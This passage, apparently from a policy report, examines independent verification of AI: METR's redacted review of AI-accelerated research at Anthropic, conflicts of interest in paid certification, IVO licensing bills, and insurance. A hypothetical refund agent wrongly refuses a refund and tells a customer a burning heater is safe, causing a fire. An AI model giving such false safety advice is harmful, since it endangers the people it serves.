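| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that developers tune their models to benchmarks to different degrees.

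METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still wait days for the results, and all ten may fail.

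### What Anthropic published and what METR read

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it still called an overall speed-up above two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

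The two versions gave nearly the same number, but readers of the public one could not see how unsure the company was about whether it had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

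In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions. These reviews are evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still publish an unwelcome verdict.

Readers can check much less of the November assessment. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But the published benchmark estimates range from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR's reasons for settling on an estimate near two include evidence that readers cannot weigh. METR acknowledged that readers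 have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The terms it announced in October are narrower, so future METR reports may include more.

### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. The argument has some force even for people who worry about the pace of AI, since publishing ways to make faster progress would speed it up further. But a company would also want to keep this information secret for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction.

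Companies also have reason to fear leaks through evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. It restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames (METR (2026)).

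A redaction can mislead even if everything left in the report is true. Suppose a tester examines a year of the refund agent's decisions, with equal numbers of requests each month. The agent got 0.5% of requests wrong in each of six months and 3% wrong in each of the other six, for an average of 1.75%, or a loss of $35,000 a month. The vendor then redacts four of the bad months as confidential. The remaining eight average about 1.1%, which suggests a monthly loss of $22,500. If the tester may still publish the overall average and state that the missing months were worse, the shop can estimate its losses correctly without seeing every month's figures. If the tester may publish only the remaining figures, the shop will underestimate its losses by more than a third.

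METR, Apollo and Transluce have the right to explain how redactions affect their conclusions, which protects readers who trust the evaluator against the second outcome. To check the evaluator, someone else has to see the full evidence. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee that oversees OpenAI, but that committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation. A second outside evaluator or a regulator would be more independent. Companies could also let redactions expire. By 2029, details of how Anthropic sped up its research in 2026 will probably be worth little to its rivals, but outsiders could still use them to check whether METR judged the evidence well.

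## Who pays the verifier, and how that affects the verdict

METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, but most verifiers earn their income from fees. The vendor of a refund agent normally chooses and pays the firm that certifies the agent. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, after the bond market, where the company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it.

### How leniency wins clients

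Suppose several firms certify refund agents and shops treat all their certificates alike. The vendor of a bad agent can charge up to $50,000 a month more with a certificate, so it looks for a firm that is likely to pass it. A strict firm fails the agent and loses the vendor's business, while a lenient firm passes it and can expect another fee next year, and perhaps fees from other vendors who hear about it.

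The lenient firm also attracts vendors of good agents, because a firm that knows its verdict in advance can skip most of the testing, work faster and charge less. These vendors gain nothing by paying more for a certificate that shops cannot tell from the cheaper one. Strict firms then have to relax or close, even if nobody takes a bribe. This is the lemons problem that Akerlof described in the used-car market.

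Reputation should prevent certifiers from passing bad agents to earn more fees. If shops discover that a certifier has done this, its certificates lose their value and vendors stop buying them. Suppose a certifier expects its reputation to bring in $5 million of future profit, and could earn an extra $200,000 by passing ten bad agents. Refusing to pass them is more profitable if the chance of being caught and losing that future profit is above 4%.

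A refund agent's errors may be less likely to come to light, because customers who wrongly receive money rarely complain. A new verifier also has little future income to lose, and a buyer who needs a certificate only to complete a purchasing form has no reason to prefer a strict one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that an auditor can profit from being known among its clients as lenient. They also found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, which gives auditors some incentive to be accurate.

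### Credit ratings before 2008

The big credit-rating agencies had valuable reputations to protect and few competitors, yet Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that having issuers pay for their own ratings helped inflate those ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues describe two studies that tried to detect such bias.

Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans or bonds. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, so the agency evidently had staff who could have produced better ratings than the ones it sold. The difference in accuracy between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

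Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in method alone would not obviously produce that pattern, though valuable clients may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which the credit rating agencies would charge for their ratings up front. An agency could then earn something from a review even if the issuer disliked the result, but the issuer still chose the agency.

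### What an honest certifier may leave out

A certifier can be honest and still tell buyers very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose refund agents are worth between $10,000 and $60,000 a month to a shop, spread evenly across that range, and vendors have no costs. A single firm certifies agents by a standard so low that they all meet it. If shops assume that any vendor without a certificate has the worst agent, they offer that vendor $10,000. They offer $35,000, the average value, for a certified agent. Every vendor will therefore pay up to $25,000 a month for a certificate, even though it doesn't help shops compare its agent with the others.

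If the firm instead published what each agent was worth, its most profitable fee would be $12,500, and only the half of vendors with the better agents would pay it. The firm would earn an average of $6,250 per vendor, a quarter of what it earns from the uninformative certificate.

The example depends on shops distrusting uncertified agents, but shops have little reason to do so while most agents are uncertified. It also treats quality as fixed. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) explains that when producers choose how much to invest in quality, a certifier has to reveal information to give them a reason to invest.

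According to *Coarse Grades*, Underwriters Laboratories and similar certifiers typically treat exact test results as confidential. In the US, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but the certifiers in that model choose only how much to reveal and do not lie. Competition becomes dangerous when certifiers can win clients by distorting their findings, because lenient firms can then drive out strict ones.

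### Allegations of worthless SOC 2 reports

In March 2026 an anonymous client accused Delve, a compliance-software start-up, of supplying customers with fabricated evidence for SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, which customers could accept with a click. Auditors' conclusions were allegedly written before the auditors had reviewed anything. Over six months, more than 99% of customers supposedly went through one of two audit firms, and Delve's staff told the client that no customer had ever failed an audit.

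IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve denies the claims. The company says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly fake evidence was standard templates.

Shnider (2026), in *Fraudulent GRC Allegations*, highlights the claim that nearly 500 reports contained identical risk assessments. Shnider works for Coalfire, which also sells assessments. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, highlights the claim that 321 of 322 public web pages describing customers' security listed identical controls. Both repeat the anonymous client's account, so neither independently confirms it. Honest use of templates could explain identical lists of controls, but not minutes of meetings that never happened or an auditor who accepted those minutes.

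The price also raises doubts. DeepDelver says Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added certification for ISO 27001 (a security standard) and a 200-hour penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system. Even if everything else were free, $6,000 would pay for the penetration test at only $30 an hour.

The accountants' professional body has since tightened its checks on firms that issue SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may now compare about five of a firm's reports. If the reports have identical risk assessments and testing procedures, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work did not meet professional standards. A reviewer who read only one report would often miss the problem. However,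 Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out that a new audit firm can sell reports before its first review. For some buyers, the review therefore comes late.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment terms change verdicts comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licences for false reports and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

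Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. Roughly half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the team changed four things:

- It assigned auditors to factories at random.
- It paid them from a central pool, at a flat rate of about $900 per factory in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
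- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
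| The colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of particle readings exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the whole change.

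About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. The drop was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories probably cut pollution most because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also inflate the 0.21 estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped.

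The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The team tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per factory. It warned that the results could fade over time, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

Like a pollution reading, an AI agent's error rate can be measured again by a second tester, if the vendor keeps the tested version available. An auditor's opinion that a vendor's policies are adequate is much harder to check again.

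### AIUC's insurance and its incentives

Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that AIUC has conflicts of interest at every step because it writes the standard, tests vendors against it, issues the certificates and insures the vendors. An easier standard would bring in more certification fees, and each newly certified vendor is a potential insurance customer.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), chief executive Rune Kvist argues that insurance creates a financial reason to reduce risk and that insurers can insist on precautions. A rating agency, by contrast, does not have to repay investors when a bond it rated highly defaults.

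How well the reply holds depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. The bad refund agent's extra mistakes cost a shop $50,000 a month, or $600,000 a year. Suppose a policy covers those mistakes, and AIUC makes $20,000 from certifying the agent. With invented but plausible terms, its expected loss shrinks quickly:

| Terms, each added to those above | AIUC's expected loss from certifying the bad agent |
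|---|---|
| It insures every certified agent, pays every claim in full and keeps all the risk | $600,000 |
| The policy pays at most $250,000 a year | $250,000 |
| Other insurers take on 80% of the risk (reinsurance) | $50,000 |
| Only one certified agent in four has the insurance | $12,500 |

AIUC would lose money by being lenient under the first three sets of terms, but would gain $7,500 under the last. Its policy limits, its reinsurance and the share of certified agents that are insured do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest to its actual terms. Reinsurance does not necessarily make AIUC careless, because a reinsurer that keeps paying claims can demand stricter tests or withdraw.

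AIUC could also certify a mediocre agent and charge it a higher premium. The higher premium would protect AIUC's insurance business, but a shop that saw only the certificate would not know about the extra risk. A policy that covers leaked data but not ordinary wrong refunds gives AIUC no financial reason to measure wrong refunds carefully.

The founders' reply also doesn't address the auditors. Vendors choose them, and the reply mentions no penalty for an auditor when a certified agent fails. Zeltser warns that competition for repeat business, which has already hurt the credibility of SOC reports, could affect how thorough AIUC-1 auditors are.

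### Remedies

| Remedy | In the refund case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An outside body picks the vendor's auditor | The auditor may know little about AI agents |
| Pooled fees | Vendors pay into a fund that pays all auditors | An auditor can take the flat fee and do little work |
| Re-audits | A second tester repeats some tests without warning | The vendor may have changed the agent in the meantime |
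| Disclosure of fees | The certificate states what the vendor paid | Shops may not know what a proper audit costs |
| Separation of roles | Different organisations write the standard, test the agent and insure it | The vendor may still choose and pay the tester |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer pays for certain harms, so it has a reason to check the agent | The insurer may raise its price without checking anything |

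Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and probably the weakest. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the old audits were unreliable, but the system continued. Disclosure could still help a shop spot an audit that cost less than the testing it supposedly included.

Random assignment, pooled fees and re-audits work better together. If auditors are paid more but not re-checked, they can keep the extra money without doing better work, and if re-checks are the only change, clients still have a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. AIUC already approves its auditors, so without waiting for a law it could assign them at random, pay them from pooled certification fees and hire another firm to repeat some of their work. Vendors would then no longer choose their auditors, though AIUC would still have an interest in selling certificates.

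Re-audits need large penalties to deter cheating. Suppose a verifier gains $20,000 by passing a bad agent, and a second tester re-checks one certificate in five using the 300-request trial described earlier. The trial catches a bad agent about 95% of the time, so the verifier has a 19% chance of being caught. The penalty must therefore exceed about $105,000 to outweigh the gain. Good agents also fail the trial about 2% of the time, so punishing a pattern of failures would be fairer than punishing a single one.

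Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors of AI developers. Many assessors are small and can't easily risk offending a client. Donations can also replace fees, but donors have interests too. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists AIUC among the funders of AVERI, the nonprofit through which Brundage promotes independent audits.

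Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three recent proposals for checking AI developers. It rates OpenAI's as the weakest because developers would hire their own auditors and the government would set only the audit method. Fathom promotes a rival model in which the government licenses the verifiers.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI published in AI Frontiers, objects that developers would typically choose and pay licensed verifiers too. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. A developer would still pay its insurer, but the insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged a careless developer. A blog post from the same institute adds that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains more from fire safety than any one homeowner does, because a fireproof house also protects the houses next door.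 An insurer of several AI developers might likewise pay for safety work that no single developer would fund.

Requiring every developer to buy insurance would remove one weakness in AIUC's position. Low policy limits and heavy reinsurance could still leave the insurer with little at stake. The law would also have to set a high minimum limit, make the insurer keep part of the risk, and stop developers from buying cover from an insurer they own.

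Insurers also do not always inspect what they cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify policyholders' precautions. Insurers of AI likewise often cannot tell which models a customer uses or whether its claimed safeguards exist.

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, AIUC co-founder Dattani (2026) suggests a mutual insurer with the leading AI companies' own money at stake. Dattani expects the insurer to enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. Each company would have a reason to object to a rival's carelessness, and would know enough to recognise it. But the members might agree on standards that suit them all.

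## Government licensing and the legal effect of certification

AIUC writes the standard behind its certificates and approves the auditors who apply it, and no public body oversees either job. Lawmakers in Congress and several American states have proposed that governments license private verifiers. Some of the proposals would also let a certificate protect its holder in court.

### Regulatory markets

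Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed the idea of "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers summarises it as a system in which AI developers must pay for oversight from private regulators, which governments license and hold accountable for safety. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued for a similar system and compared it with bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation and calls the private regulators independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

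Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a system in which a government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check for them. Each IVO sets its own technical criteria and certifies developers' products that meet them. A product loses its certificate if it stops meeting the criteria, and an IVO loses its licence if it is no longer independent of the industry.

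Suppose a state wants to stop refund agents from telling customers that dangerous products are safe. One independent verification organization (IVO) might send each agent 3,000 staged complaints, while another might read the code and a random sample of real conversations. Vendors would choose between the two. If agents that one IVO had certified kept giving dangerous advice, the state could bar that IVO from the market without designing a test itself.

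Hadfield's proposal would require developers to take part, whereas Fathom's marketplace is voluntary. Fathom has since argued that participation should be compulsory where a failure could be catastrophic, and voluntary where the risk is ordinary harm to people and property.

In practice, governments might not set the outcomes themselves. Under Connecticut's law and Minnesota's bill, an IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk in its application, and officials accept or reject the definition.

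### State laws and bills

California's SB 813 offered developers the most legal protection. The law firm Pillsbury describes an early version in which the state attorney general would designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Certification would give a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. The bill failed in 2026.

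Connecticut passed a milder law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs for a voluntary pilot from October 2027 to March 2031. The pilot replaces a similar one in another of that spring's bills, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026).

A Connecticut certificate serves only as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage within the IVO's approved scope. A company cannot use it against the attorney general or a state agency. It also cannot rely on the certificate if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. IVOs must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, setting or intended use. That would help when a vendor changes a product after certification,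 as long as the IVO learns of the change.

The Connecticut pilot covers AI "models". A refund agent is a model with tools and instructions added, so its vendor may not be able to have the whole agent certified. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) would set up a voluntary scheme, under the state's commerce commissioner, that covers applications as well as models. It would also create a presumption against liability for harm from a certified product.

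Under Minnesota's bill, the commissioner would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a product it certified caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, though the IVO might first get a chance to fix the problem. This is strict, because acceptable risk is rarely zero. An IVO could lose its licence over an agent that gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, even if that rate is well within the agent's limit. Connecticut's commissioner may revoke approval over such a harm if it reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods.

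The New York State Assembly's bill *A. 11636* (2026) would require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo yearly verification. The verifier would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings, and whether its redactions were lawful. Outsiders cannot make this last check when a company edits an evaluator's report. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers.

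Virginia has only ordered a study. The General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directed a state commission to examine whether a framework for IVOs was feasible and, if so, whether to license them. The report was due by 1 November 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

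The bill covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer is one that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need a yearly audit to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. The IVO's review is more demanding, because a developer can pass the yearly audit by following a weak framework.

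"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack. This test could allow a lot of risk. For example, if a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $10 billion, so an IVO that simply compared the two figures would approve the model.

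An IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge them. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A developer that broke the verification rules would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, and one that defied a suspension would face up to $10 million a day.

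A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make, so IVOs would have a strong reason to report problems in writing.

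The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names measures in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Independent audits are the main feature that sets the Illinois measure apart, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. New York's verification bill would probably be preempted too. The schemes in Connecticut and Minnesota would be less likely to be preempted, because they are voluntary for developers.

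| | Who must take part | Who approves verifiers | What they check | Effect in injury suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (failed) | Nobody | Attorney general | Safety of models and applications | Affirmative defence |
| Connecticut pilot (law) | Nobody | Consumer protection department | Risks that each IVO proposes | Admissible as evidence |
| Minnesota SF 4636 (bill) | Nobody | Commerce commissioner | Risks that each IVO proposes | Rebuttable presumption |
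| New York A. 11636 (bill) | Large frontier developers | A state office, from 2029 | Compliance with the developer's own framework | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Very large frontier developers | Under Secretary of Commerce | Whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate | None for developers, immunity for IVOs |

The refund agent's vendor is almost certainly too small to fall under the compulsory schemes. They might cover the company that built the underlying model, but a good report on its defences against cyberattacks would give the shop no information about wrong refunds.

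### Immunity, defences and presumptions

Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that her heater smells of burning and asks for a refund. The agent refuses and tells her the heater is safe. The heater then catches fire and does $100,000 of damage to her home. She sues the vendor, whose agent has an IVO's certificate covering dangerous advice. Without a special law, she would have to show that the vendor was probably careless and that its carelessness probably caused the damage.

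Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes the vendor is not liable unless the customer rebuts this, for example with logs showing that the vendor had seen ten similar replies and done nothing. Minnesota's bill does not specify how much evidence she would need. She would have to prove her case even without the presumption, so it would make a big difference only if the court demanded strong proof to overturn it.

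With an affirmative defence, the vendor has to prove that it held a valid certificate for the risk in question. If it does, it wins even if the customer has shown that the vendor was careless. Under the early version of SB 813, the customer could have won only by showing intentional misconduct.

The FRONTIER Act would give immunity to IVOs but not to developers. Immunity stops a case before the court considers whether anyone was careless. After a catastrophe, victims could still sue the developer under ordinary law. They could sue the IVO that had approved its safeguards only for deaths and serious injuries, not for property loss alone, and would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the harm resulted from the IVO's wilful misconduct.

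One argument for protecting IVOs in this way is that a single catastrophe could cost more than a small testing firm will ever earn, and firms that faced such claims might refuse the work. But immunity also removes a reason to be careful, which leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main incentive.

Connecticut's rule is weaker than any of these. The vendor could show its certificate to the court, and the judge or jury would decide how much weight to give it. A certificate based on thorough tests for dangerous advice might persuade them, while one based on a review of paperwork might not. Under an affirmative defence, both certificates would have the same legal effect.

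These rules also affect what vendors will pay for a certificate. Suppose ten customers a year bring claims like the heater case, each with a 60% chance of winning $100,000. The vendor can expect to pay $600,000 a year. A presumption that cut the customers' chances to 40% would save it $200,000, and an affirmative defence that defeated every claim would save it $600,000. The vendor would therefore want the certificate even if no shop asked for it. It would prefer whichever IVO granted it most easily, and the customers who lost their claims would have no say in that choice.

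None of the three state schemes would help the shop recover a wrong refund, because they concern injuries and property damage, not money paid by mistake. The shop might benefit if the customer whose house burned sued the shop too, because Minnesota's presumption applies to the certified product and is not limited to the developer.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

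The accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
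| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is complying |

A company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract, because the commitments set no date for finishing an audit. They also do not define a qualified or independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. For example, one might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors' work. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), asks for rules too, arguing that they would protect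 careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors.

Both critics would gain from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, and an accreditation requirement would shut out some of its competitors, perhaps including research groups that know more about AI models than accounting firms do. But the commitments do leave a gap. METR has six staff inside Anthropic, for instance, and nothing in the commitments settles whether that counts as hiring an external auditor. The FRONTIER Act and the New York bill both go further by barring fees that depend on the audit's result and financial stakes between a developer and its auditor.

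### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit, and developers must show that systems for these uses meet the Act's requirements before selling them. Refund handling is not on the list, but a vendor of refund agents that also sold an agent for sorting job applications would have to comply for the second product.

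For most uses on the list, developers assess their own systems, so Europe's compulsory check is often first-party. Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, must be assessed by a notified body unless the developer has followed approved standards. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has designated to carry out these checks. The developer chooses and pays it. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified body.

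The Act's requirements are broad. The detail comes from harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the European Commission has formally recognised. If a developer follows one, regulators assume it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. This presumption of conformity can be overturned, like Minnesota's, but it concerns compliance with the Act rather than compensation for an injured customer.

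CEPA, a think tank, reports that Europe's standards bodies published the first standard for the EU AI Act in July 2026. It covers how developers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls, and will carry a presumption of conformity only once the Commission recognises it. An ISO 42001 certificate can't replace it because ISO 42001 does not address the Act's legal duties. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards, which large companies can afford but small vendors may struggle with.

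The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but postponed some of the most demanding ones until 2027 and 2028. Until then, a buyer of a hiring agent in Europe cannot assume the vendor has completed even the self-assessment.

### The case for and against private verifiers

Europe's delay supports the case for private verifiers, because detailed public rules take years to write and AI changes within months. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. A law that named SWE-Bench Pro as its test would have become outdated, since OpenAI recommended that benchmark and later withdrew the recommendation. Fathom adds that competing IVOs can improve their methods while the government can still remove those whose work fails.

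Even with private verifiers, the government would need experts. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of its plan adequate, and revoking a licence would require judging that the IVO's methods had failed or become obsolete. An agency that could do this well might be able to write good standards itself. Expert panels could help, and judging a proposed test is easier than inventing one. But the new office would have only 180 days to write three sets of regulations, and the bill's only fees pay for a register of developers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the bill hardly sets up the office.

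In Minnesota, an IVO's changes to its methods would take effect as soon as it notified the commissioner, who would then have six months to reject them. An IVO could quickly close a newly discovered gap in its tests, but it could also certify products under easier tests before the commissioner had checked them.

Under most of these schemes, developers would still choose their own IVO, which creates a conflict of interest. The federal scheme could make the problem worse because so few companies are "very large". An IVO with three clients would lose a third of its income if one left, while the developer could move to another IVO. Fathom concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary certification better than compulsory certification. The FRONTIER Act would require a federal watchdog to report every year on how many IVOs there were and whether they were independent of the industry.

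The threat of losing a licence also works better for common failures than for rare ones. If an IVO certified refund agents that gave dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations, complaints would expose the problem within weeks. If it approved a model with a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years. For catastrophic risks, the government would therefore have to judge an IVO by its methods before a failure occurred, for example by ordering a second assessment, which the FRONTIER Act allows.

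Connecticut should produce some of the first evidence on whether this approach works. Its consumer protection department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, with help from the University of Connecticut. The pilot opens only 15 months before that deadline, and the department must approve IVOs before they can certify anything, so the evaluation may have few certified models to examine and even fewer lawsuits.

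## Performance guarantees and insurance

The state licensing schemes would not repay the shop for a wrong refund, so the shop needs a contract in which someone promises to pay. Vendors and insurers offer four main kinds of promise, which are easy to confuse.

### Four promises

An uptime promise covers whether the service is running. If a vendor promises 99.9% availability, the agent can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month before the customer gets a credit on its bill. The vendor still meets this promise if the agent answers every message but gets 3% of refunds wrong.

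A performance guarantee covers the quality of the work. The vendor might promise that its agent will get no more than 0.5% of requests wrong in any month, and agree to pay for mistakes above that level. The guarantee is worth no more than the vendor can pay. If 200 shops each claimed $50,000 after a bad month, the vendor would owe $10 million.

Insurance with a performance trigger backs a vendor's performance guarantee with an insurer's money. The insurer pays when measured performance falls below the agreed level, and nobody has to prove that the vendor was careless.

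Liability insurance pays when someone else has a legal claim against the policyholder. The shop's policy can cover a claim from the customer whose heater caught fire, but not a wrong refund, because that is the shop's own loss. The vendor's policy could cover that loss if the shop has a valid claim against the vendor.

| Promise | What triggers payment | Who pays | What the shop gets for 300 wrong refunds in a month |
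|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime promise | An outage | Vendor | Nothing |
| Performance guarantee | An error rate above 0.5% | Vendor | $50,000, if the vendor has it |
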